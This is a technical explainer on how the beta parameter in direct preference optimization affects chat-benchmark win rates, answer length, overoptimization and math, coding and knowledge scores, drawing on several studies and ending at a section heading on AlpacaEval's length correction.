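# Choosing beta in direct preference optimization: chat win rates against math, coding and knowledge scores

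## What beta controls and what the benchmarks measure

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then trains the language model by trial and error to produce answers that score highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

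In direct preference optimization, beta sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Typical values run from 0.01 to 0.2, though Rafailov and colleagues used values up to 0.5 for a summarization task. People who train chat models often say that a low beta raises scores on chat benchmarks, partly by making answers longer, but lowers scores on math, coding and factual knowledge. Few studies measure both effects in the same training runs, so most of the evidence comes from comparing separate studies. A fair comparison requires knowing what beta does in the loss and what a point on each benchmark represents.

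### The starting model and the preference pairs

DPO comes near the end of training a chat model. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DPO starts from the resulting SFT model, which can already follow instructions and solve problems, and measures every change against a frozen copy of it called the reference model. For one dialogue dataset, Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model, so they fine-tuned a base model on only the preferred answers and used the result as the reference.

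A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Human raters labeled the pairs in the 2023 summarization and dialogue experiments. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most currently popular datasets use a strong language model to rate the answers instead.

### The objective and its optimum

DPO inherits its goal from RLHF. The goal is to find the model $\pi$ that maximizes

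$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model writes $y$ in reply to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good the answer is. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different. Beta is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of that divergence.

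This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by beta and collecting terms turns it into the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are the same, so that particular distribution is the best model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

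The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e$ raised to the reward over beta, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. A very large beta leaves the reference model unchanged. As beta goes to zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward answer among those the reference model could have written.

If two answers to the same prompt have rewards that differ by 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds of the better answer against the worse one by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. That factor is $e$, about 2.7, at beta 0.1 and $e^{10}$, about 22,000, at beta 0.01. If the reference model writes the worse answer 100 times as often as the better one, the optimal model still writes the worse answer about 37 times as often at beta 0.1, but writes the better answer about 220 times as often at beta 0.01.

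Under the preference model that DPO uses (given below), a reward gap of 0.1 means that a rater picks the higher-reward answer about 52.5% of the time. At beta 0.01, a preference this slight in the labels becomes a near-certainty in the optimal model's output. This is welcome if raters preferred clearer explanations, but the optimal model amplifies a slight preference for longer or bulleted answers by the same factor.

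The formula also bears on the claim about lost ability, because it applies to each prompt separately. Where all answers to a prompt have equal reward, the optimal model equals the reference model at any beta. In the idealized problem, then, a low beta damages math only if the reward on math prompts favors wrong answers. Real networks share weights across prompts, though, so an update on a pair about travel advice also shifts the probabilities of algebra solutions. The KL term in the objective covers only prompts from $\mathcal{D}$. The theory therefore gives a reason to suspect that lowering beta harms performance outside the training data, but no estimate of how much.

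### The loss

The optimum is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward. Let $\rho(y)$ stand for the log-ratio of an answer, which is the logarithm of its probability under a given model minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. With $\rho^*$ for the log-ratio under the optimal model, the reward is

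$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\rho^*(y)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, takes the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 to be $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference of rewards enters, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\rho_\theta$ for the log-ratio under that model, the loss is

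$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the preference pairs. Each log-ratio compares how likely the trained model and the reference model are to write a given answer. The difference between the two log-ratios, before multiplication by beta, is the log-ratio margin. It starts at zero, since the two models start out identical, and training pushes it up.

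The KL constraint enters this loss only implicitly, through the reference model, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). The loss has no KL term. It is computed from four log-probabilities per pair (two answers under two models), without sampling from the model to measure how far it has moved from the reference.

With a smaller beta, the model must change more to fit a pair to the same degree. The modeled preference for the chosen answer reaches 90% when beta times the margin equals $\log 9$, about 2.2, so the margin must reach about 22 at beta 0.1 and about 220 at beta 0.01. If the rejected answer is 500 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word) and the whole change falls on it, a margin of 22 lowers the probability of each of its tokens by about 4% on average, and a margin of 220 lowers it by about 36%.

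Nor does training stop at 90%. The loss on a single pair keeps falling for as long as its margin grows. What changes is the strength of the push, which the gradient of the loss shows:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

with $\hat r(y)=\beta\,\rho_\theta(y)$, the reward that the model implicitly assigns. The bracket on the right raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one. The $\sigma$ in front is a weight that starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the pair comes into the right order. At a margin of 22 the weight has fallen to 0.1 if beta is 0.1, and has only reached about 0.45 if beta is 0.01. With a low beta, pairs that the model already ranks correctly go on pulling at it. Rafailov and colleagues found the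 weight necessary: when they removed it, the model could degenerate into repeating a single word.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so the margin can grow while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Lambert describes this as common and notes that the lost probability may go to text that appears in neither answer, with effects that are poorly understood. This is one of the more plausible ways DPO could hurt abilities that the preference pairs don't cover.

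Rafailov and colleagues measured how reward changes with distance from the reference model in a setting where they knew the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and ran DPO at beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 steps they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO reached a higher reward at a given divergence than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, which established that DPO optimizes its objective efficiently. The experiment included no chat, math or knowledge benchmarks, so it provides no evidence on whether greater divergence lowers those scores.

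Lambert writes that beta explicitly sets the KL distance from the reference model, which is right for the exact optimum of a fixed reward. But beta also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it shrinks every update, and a run with a fixed number of steps may stop well short of the optimum. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference data at fourteen values of beta with the learning rate fixed. The KL divergence per token was 0.04 at beta 0.0005, peaked at 1.0 at beta 0.0025, then fell steadily, to 0.54 at beta 0.01 and 0.01 at beta 0.3. These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent and trained only small adapter matrices (LoRA) added to the network. Most DPO runs use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancel most of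 beta's effect on update size. Kruzhilov estimates that this hides the effect for beta between 0.01 and 0.2, and in his AdamW runs the model stayed stuck near the reference only at beta values of a millionth or less. In the range people use, a lower beta therefore still means a model further from its reference, but beta alone doesn't determine how far.

Kruzhilov also notes that the derivation above assumes the raters' noise has a fixed size. Without that assumption, the beta in the loss is the strength of the KL penalty divided by the noise in the labels, and the two cannot be estimated separately from the data. A beta of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a different KL penalty when the labels are noisier, which helps explain why the same value can suit one dataset and not another. Lambert says that the best value depends on the model and the data.

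### Length-normalized DPO and its scale

Some recent work reports beta values of 2, 5 or 10, which look enormous next to 0.1. They belong to a variant, length-normalized DPO, that divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, a study of training on several answers per prompt, use this loss for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\rho_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

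where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and $\rho_\theta$ is the same log-ratio as in the standard loss. The purpose of the division is to reduce length bias. In the standard loss the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a small change per token adds up to a large margin on a long answer. In the normalized loss the average change per token counts.

The last addition is a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term with weight $\alpha$, which Leng and colleagues set to 1. It trains the model to produce the chosen answer, which keeps that answer's probability from falling. Beta does not scale this term, so results from runs that include it do not transfer directly to plain DPO at an equivalent beta.

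Conversion between the scales is a matter of dividing by the length. A normalized beta of 5 acts like a standard beta of 0.01 on a 500-token answer and like 0.05 on a 100-token answer. For the values that Leng and colleagues tried on their 4- and 7-billion-parameter models, the standard equivalents are these:

| Length-normalized beta | On a 100-token answer | On a 500-token answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
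| 2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

For answers of ordinary chat length, normalized beta values that look high correspond to standard betas at or below the low end of the usual range. Dividing the normalized beta by the answer's length in tokens gives an exact standard equivalent only when both answers have the same length. If the chosen answer has 500 tokens and the rejected one has 100, a normalized beta of 5 weights the chosen answer's log-ratio by 0.01 and the rejected answer's by 0.05, and no single standard beta reproduces both weights.

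### What the benchmarks count

The claim about beta contrasts two kinds of benchmarks. In chat benchmarks, a judge model evaluates each answer. In math, coding and knowledge benchmarks, a program compares the output with an answer key or runs it against tests.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 open-ended requests | Judge compares the answer with one from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of 2022 |
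| AlpacaEval 2 | The same 805 | Judge compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn conversations | Judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult requests from real users | Judge compares the answer with one from an early GPT-4 (original version) |
| GSM8K | 1,319 grade-school word problems | Final number against a key |
| MATH | 5,000 competition problems | Final answer against a key |
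| HumanEval | 164 Python functions to write | Unit tests |
| MMLU | About 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Chosen letter against a key |
| IFEval | About 540 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count | A program checks each instruction |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard report win rates, so their scores depend on the opponent. A model scores much higher against text-davinci-003 than against GPT-4 Turbo, and a five-point gain on AlpacaEval 1 does not predict the gain on AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 2 gives both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Win rates also depend on the judge. Kruzhilov kept the AlpacaEval 2 prompts and the GPT-4 Turbo answers but used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, so his win rates can be compared with each other but not with published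 leaderboards.

MT-Bench scores a model's answers without comparing them to another model's. Ten of its 80 conversations are about math and ten are about coding, but a judge grades these too, so a good MT-Bench score is weak evidence that a model has kept its math or coding skills.

For benchmarks with an answer key, the useful measure is capability retention, which compares the score after DPO with the SFT model's score on the same test. A high score after DPO may simply reflect a strong SFT model. HumanEval measures retention coarsely, since each problem is worth 0.6 points. MMLU is the least affected by style, because many evaluation programs only check which of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability, so the model never writes an answer whose length or presentation could matter. IFEval falls between the chat benchmarks and those with an answer key, because its requests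 resemble chat but its checking is mechanical.

### Why a judge and an answer key can disagree

GSM8K checks a reply's final answer against a key. If the correct answer to a word problem is 48, a reply that says only "48" gets full marks, while one that restates the question, works through it under headings and arrives at 42 gets none. A judge model without the key may well prefer the longer reply, especially if it does not redo the arithmetic. Most AlpacaEval prompts ask for advice or explanations and have no single correct answer, so the judge has little basis for its choice besides how good the reply looks.

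In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues checked their GPT-4 judge against human raters by comparing DPO and PPO summaries of Reddit posts. Human raters preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary better captured the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. Changing the judge's instructions had turned a narrow loss for DPO into a win on the same summaries. The researchers' explanation was that GPT-4 under the simple prompt favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Under either prompt, GPT-4 still agreed with the human raters on this comparison at least as often as they agreed with each other (67% to 70%, against 65%).

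Scoring against an answer key can also go wrong, because the grading script must extract the answer before checking it. A model that has learned to surround its code with explanation may fail a HumanEval problem despite writing a correct function, because the script did not extract it. A drop of a few points after DPO can therefore come from formatting, and the only way to tell is to read the failed outputs.

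DPO is also likely to do better on the model-judged benchmarks at any value of beta when a strong language model has labeled the preference pairs. The training labels and the chat scores then come from the same kind of rater and often share its habits, whereas GSM8K uses an answer key that had no part in the labeling. Lambert notes that GPT-4 is known for favoring long answers and answers that resemble its own. A model that fits such pairs closely learns those preferences along with the sounder ones, and an AlpacaEval judge from the same model family rewards both.

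## How chat scores change as beta is lowered

In January 2024 Hugging Face released one of the first public sweeps of beta on chat models. Its README, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, lists ten values, 0.01 and then 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, all at one fixed learning rate. The developers tested these values on two 7-billion-parameter models. They trained the SFT model behind Zephyr, Hugging Face's own chat model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs labeled by GPT-4. They trained OpenHermes-2.5, already a capable chat model, on pairs from the OpenOrca data. They repeated every run with IPO and KTO, two relatives of DPO, for sixty runs in total, and scored the results with MT-Bench.

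The value 0.01 does not fit the pattern of the other values in the grid. According to the README, the developers added it to every comparison because they had found that so small a beta can be effective in certain configurations. That is a weaker claim than the common rule that a lower beta gives a better chat model.

Hugging Face's grid of ten beta values was also poorly suited to testing the rule. In the AlpacaEval 2 sweep in *LSC-DPO* (2026), DPO's length-controlled win rate rose only from 6.6% to 8.7% as beta fell from 0.8 to 0.1, then reached 19.2% at 0.01. If that pattern is typical, nine of the ten values lie where changing beta has the least effect, and none lies between 0.01 and 0.1, where most of the rise occurred.

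Each MT-Bench score is the average of only 160 grades. If the grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average has a standard error of about 0.16, and somewhat more in practice because the grades for the two turns of a conversation tend to be correlated. A 0.1-point difference between neighboring betas is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also reports DPO's best chat result at a low beta. On the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO at beta 0.01, won 64.5% of comparisons, the highest win rate of any method in the study. The opponent was an instruction-tuned baseline rather than GPT-4 Turbo, so the figure is not comparable with ordinary AlpacaEval 2 scores. DPO's results depended heavily on beta, while the paper's own method did well across a wider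 range of values.

### Below 0.01

When the lowest beta in a sweep is 0.01 and it scores best, the sweep can't show whether 0.005 would have done better. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested lower values in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. To compare eight preference losses fairly, they tuned each one separately. For DPO, they tried beta values of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, each at several learning rates between 3×10⁻⁷ and 1×10⁻⁶.

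Three of their four set-ups were for chat. In these they fine-tuned a base model on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 dialogues, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with the Adam optimizer and batches of 128 pairs. They measured chat quality by AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In the fourth set-up the model summarized Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and GPT-4o compared its summaries with reference ones. The best DPO settings were these:

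| Model and preference data | Best beta | Best learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 0.05 | 7×10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 1×10⁻⁶ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 1×10⁻⁶ |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 3×10⁻⁷ |

The best beta was at least ten times lower than 0.1 in all three chat set-ups. At its best setting, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 19.0% on Arena-Hard, against 2.6% for the SFT model. But the lowest value tested, 0.001, was not the best in any set-up, so lowering beta stopped improving scores before it reached 0.001.

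The exact best beta is less certain than the general range it falls in. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the standard error of a length-controlled win rate was about 0.8 points, and the confidence interval on Arena-Hard was nearly 2 points either way. Gorbatovski and colleagues picked the best of about 18 runs for each Llama set-up and 24 for Mistral. If 18 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would still be about 1.5 points above the average. An error of that size can't explain a difference as large as the ten points between beta 0.1 and 0.01 in *LSC-DPO*, but it could easily reverse the order of 0.003 and 0.005.

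The learning rate complicates the comparison. Both Llama models did best on UltraFeedback at the highest learning rate in the search, and Mistral did best at the lowest. With Adam, the learning rate largely sets how far the model moves at each step, while beta sets how soon the gradient from a correctly ranked pair shrinks. Different combinations of the two can therefore leave a model equally far from its reference. Mistral's best beta of 0.005 came with a learning rate less than a third of Llama's, and there is no reason to expect that beta to be best at another rate. Hugging Face's scan used a single learning rate, so it could only find the best beta for that rate.

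Beta values also don't carry over between losses, so a recommendation such as "use a beta of 0.5" is only useful if it specifies the loss. On the same Llama 8B model and the same pairs, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best beta was 0.003 for DPO, 0.001 for IPO, 0.5 for ORPO and 1.0 for SimPO. The last two use length-normalized probabilities, which accounts for much of the difference in scale.

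Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the reference model and plotted it against the length-controlled win rate as Pareto fronts. A Pareto front includes a run only if no other run has both a higher win rate and a lower divergence. These fronts are a good way to compare losses, and DPO's was about as good as those of the other losses that compare the two answers directly. However, they can't show what happens beyond the peak win rate, because the fronts exclude runs that went further from the reference and scored worse.

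### Win rate against distance from the reference model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) includes the runs past the peak. Its experiments used human preference labels and had no known true reward.

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first had supervised fine-tuning on summarizing Reddit posts, then preference training on about 92,000 pairs of summaries. The preference training lasted one epoch (one pass through the data) at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, with seven values of beta for DPO and for each of two related losses, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

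As beta fell and the KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then declined. Researchers call the decline overoptimization, meaning that the model keeps improving at the training objective while its output gets worse. The same pattern appeared in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on the Anthropic HH dialogues, so it isn't limited to Pythia or summarization. With only 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the evidence for the rise and decline is that it recurs across many runs, not the difference between any two scores.

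A curve from earlier work on RLHF fitted the results well. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ for constants that the fit determines, it has the form

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where the win rate takes the place of the reward $R$. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The curve is steep near the reference model and flat around its top, so the first small departures bring most of the gain and a moderate error in beta near the peak costs little. One shouldn't lean on the exact formula. A simple parabola in $d$ fitted about as well, and either one is a description of these runs rather than a law from which to predict the peak for a new model.

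Where the decline began also depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones at the same settings, and began to overoptimize almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model tolerated low betas better. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, at the same learning rate, the best beta was 0.01 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.003 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

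Most low-beta runs of the largest Pythia model reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. A quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps at the batch size of 128, and the learning rate didn't finish warming up until step 150. A low beta can therefore score badly at the end of an epoch even if the same run would have scored well when stopped early. Most sweeps compare only final models, so they partly measure how well each beta suits the chosen length of training.

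The usual training curves don't show when the win rate is about to fall. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the win rate and either the loss or the accuracy with which the model ranked preference pairs. A model can separate chosen from rejected answers very well and still write poor summaries. The probability of the chosen answer isn't a simple warning sign either, because it fell while the win rate was improving and kept falling after the win rate began to drop.

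Their explanation starts with the fact that a set of preference pairs leaves much of the model's behavior undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives A and B the same probability. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. The DPO loss is then lowest when the trained model gives A and B equal probability. The loss is the same if each has a probability of one half or if both are close to zero and C has nearly all the probability. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the model can drift in many such directions without raising the loss.

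A higher beta slows the drift but doesn't necessarily prevent it. In a toy version of the problem, a small network learned from a single preference between two paths through a tree. At beta values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, it shifted substantial probability to paths that were not in the preference data.

### Answer length in the same runs

The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues includes a result on length that goes against the usual account. They took answers that each trained model had written to held-out prompts and fitted a straight line relating each answer's log-ratio (which DPO treats as a reward) to its number of tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in the log-ratio could be explained by length alone.

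Length explained more of it in small models than in large ones, and more at high betas, which keep the model close to its reference, than at low betas. The researchers hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from its reference, learns simple features such as length first.

This regression result is compatible with the claim that a low beta makes answers longer. A model that has moved far from the reference model may write much longer answers and also change its tone, content and formatting, in which case length explains a smaller share of a larger total change. The result does count against the idea that a low-beta model learns to exploit only length. The researchers also added a length penalty to the loss for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence, but win rate still declined at high divergence,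 and the decline may have become worse.

### Why the best beta moves with the data

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) varied both the preference pairs and beta. They began with Anthropic HH, about 170,000 dialogues with an assistant in which a person had chosen between two replies. They called these pairs "low gap" because the two replies are often of similar quality. For a "high gap" version, they kept each chosen reply and replaced the rejected one with the output of a small SFT model, Pythia 2.8B. A third dataset mixed the two in equal parts. They trained Pythia models of three sizes for one epoch and used GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's reply was better than the dataset's chosen reply.

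On the low-gap pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%, in line with the usual rule. But on the high-gap pairs, a higher beta gave a better model. The pattern was less regular on the mixed data.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to how much a model can learn from each pair. Two similar replies differ in ways that matter to the rater, so large updates are worthwhile. When one reply is obviously worse, the model quickly learns to tell them apart, and further updates fit accidental features of the text. This explanation is plausible because at a low beta, pairs that the model already ranks correctly continue to change it, and the model soon ranks almost all the pairs in an easy dataset correctly.

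The experiment has a confound. Every rejected reply in the high-gap data came from one small model, closely related to the models being trained. DPO could lower the loss just by making that model's style less likely, which would push the trained model away from its own usual style. So the result may depend on which model wrote the rejected replies as well as on how bad they were. Training on excellent answers paired with merely good ones from many different models might give different results, even if a judge saw a large gap in quality.

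A related test in *β-DPO* suggests that a modest share of high-gap pairs does little harm. With ordinary DPO at a fixed beta, the win rate was about 50% when 10% or 20% of the pairs were high-gap and 48% at 30%, but it fell to 29% at 40%. Wu and colleagues used these findings to build a training method that raises beta for batches with large gaps and lowers it for batches with small ones.

Small gaps do not always justify a low beta either, because labels are most likely to be wrong when the gap is small, and a low beta amplifies wrong labels as strongly as correct ones. In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, win rates improved when they discarded the 20% of pairs in each batch with the largest gradients. They describe these as the pairs with the smallest differences, and think that many had the wrong answer marked as chosen.

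Answer length probably matters too, though none of these studies isolated it. The same Llama 3B model did best at beta 0.05 on Reddit summaries and 0.01 on UltraFeedback. DPO's log-ratios are sums over tokens, so at the same beta, a short answer needs a larger change per token than a long one to reach the same margin. A 50-token summary at beta 0.1 needs the same change per token as a 500-token answer at 0.01. By this reasoning, summaries need a higher beta than chat answers, which is also consistent with the original DPO paper's use of 0.5 for summarization.

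However, the summarization optimum is the least certain of the four that Gorbatovski and colleagues report. Models trained with seven of their eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons on that task (DPO won 91.2%, compared with 35.6% for the SFT model), and with 500 test posts the standard error is over one percentage point. When almost everything works, chance largely determines which setting scores best.

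### Where the rule stops

For a chat model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained for about one epoch on pairs like UltraFeedback's, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 is likely to raise scores from a judge model. Lowering it further to 0.005 or 0.003 may raise them slightly more, but the evidence suggests that 0.001 is too low. The choice of beta seems to matter much less between 0.1 and 0.9, and every value in that range is probably too high if the chat score is the only goal.

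The turning point should come at a higher beta for a smaller model, a longer run or shorter answers. If the rejected answer is obviously bad in a large share of the pairs, even 0.1 may be too low. These studies don't establish how far the turning point moves for models much larger than 8 billion parameters, though the trend with size suggests it would come at a lower beta.

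## How much of the chat gain comes from longer answers

In the AlpacaEval 2 sweep from *LSC-DPO*, lowering DPO's beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the raw win rate by 11.9 points and the length-controlled win rate by 10.5. If the length correction works as intended, longer answers explain only a small part of the gain. How far to trust that result depends on why DPO changes answer length and what the correction removes.

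### Why DPO makes answers longer

People and judge models tend to prefer longer answers, so the chosen answer in a preference pair is more often the longer one. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a team from Meta and New York University compared the lengths of the two answers in 3,200 human-ranked pairs from the OpenAssistant dataset. The chosen answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and the other 223 pairs differed by fewer than ten words.

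The average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers can be small. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) measured it in two datasets with human labels. In the Anthropic HH dialogues, chosen replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet the models trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long as the ones in the data.

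Beta helps explain how a slight preference in the labels becomes a large change in the model's answers, because the optimal model amplifies any such preference, and does so more strongly at a low beta. Real training stops far short of that optimum but pushes the model in the same direction, and Park and colleagues found longer answers at lower betas.

The standard DPO loss also favors longer answers because its log-ratios are sums over tokens. If a model has a 1% chance of ending its answer after each token, its answers average 100 tokens. If training lowers that chance to 0.5%, the average doubles to 200. Continuing after each token becomes slightly more likely (99.5% instead of 99%), which adds 0.005 to the answer's log-ratio each time. A 500-token chosen answer continues 400 more times than a 100-token rejected one, so the margin between their log-ratios grows by 2 without any improvement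 in content. The effect reverses when the chosen answer is shorter, but such pairs are less common. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a formal proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length, the bias that length-normalized DPO is meant to reduce.

Park and colleagues also looked for the cause in the implicit reward, which is beta times the log-ratio. It had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers the trained models had written themselves. They conclude that DPO exploits length when it moves outside its training data. That may be right, but part of the relation comes from how the reward is calculated. The expected log-ratio of each token a model writes is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The implicit reward therefore tends to grow with every token, whether or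 not the model has learned to favor length, so the measured lengths are better evidence than this regression.

### Training with a length penalty

One way to find out how much of a win rate comes from length is to train a model that can't gain much from it. Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the original objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

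The derivation then runs as it does for ordinary DPO, with $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ in place of the reward, and gives this loss for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)\big]+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

When the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, the new term attributes part of the preference to length. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and a chosen answer 50 tokens longer, the term adds 0.5, which lowers the pair's weight in the first gradient step from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter.

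The sign of the new term follows from the derivation, but *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* had to reverse it in its implementation. Anyone who uses this penalty should check that answers become shorter as $\alpha$ rises.

Park and colleagues trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters at beta values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, with and without the length penalty. They sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts and asked GPT-4 to compare each with the dataset's chosen answer. The penalty brought lengths down close to those of the SFT model. At a given beta, it slightly raised the win rate on dialogues and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. With 256 prompts, the 90% confidence interval extends about 5 points either way, so a modest loss or gain could have gone undetected.

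A second comparison bears more directly on beta. With the penalty, models trained at low betas wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at beta 0.5, but their win rates were still higher, by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. This suggests that low-beta models don't win only by writing more. The penalized low-beta models had also moved much further from the reference model than the beta 0.5 models. Length was only weakly related to KL divergence in these runs, so a model can change a great deal without writing longer answers. The exact settings are uncertain because the paper gives conflicting values for $\alpha$ and for one of the betas, and names two different versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

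Length may also explain why DPO's win rate often peaks early. In an ordinary run on the dialogues at beta 0.1, the answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising for the rest of the two epochs. With the length penalty, the win rate improved steadily through both epochs. The final model beat the ordinary one with answers just over half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns the easy feature, length, first and then fails to learn the harder ones.

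DPO lengthened answers much less on data closer to what people now use to train chat models. Park and colleagues also trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback at beta 0.1. DPO raised its MT-Bench score from 5.92 to 6.48, while its answers grew by only 9%. Adding the length penalty removed about 30% of that growth, and the score was 6.50. How much DPO lengthens answers evidently depends on the data and the starting model as well as on beta, so the doubling on short dialogues and summaries doesn't apply to chat models in general.

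### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

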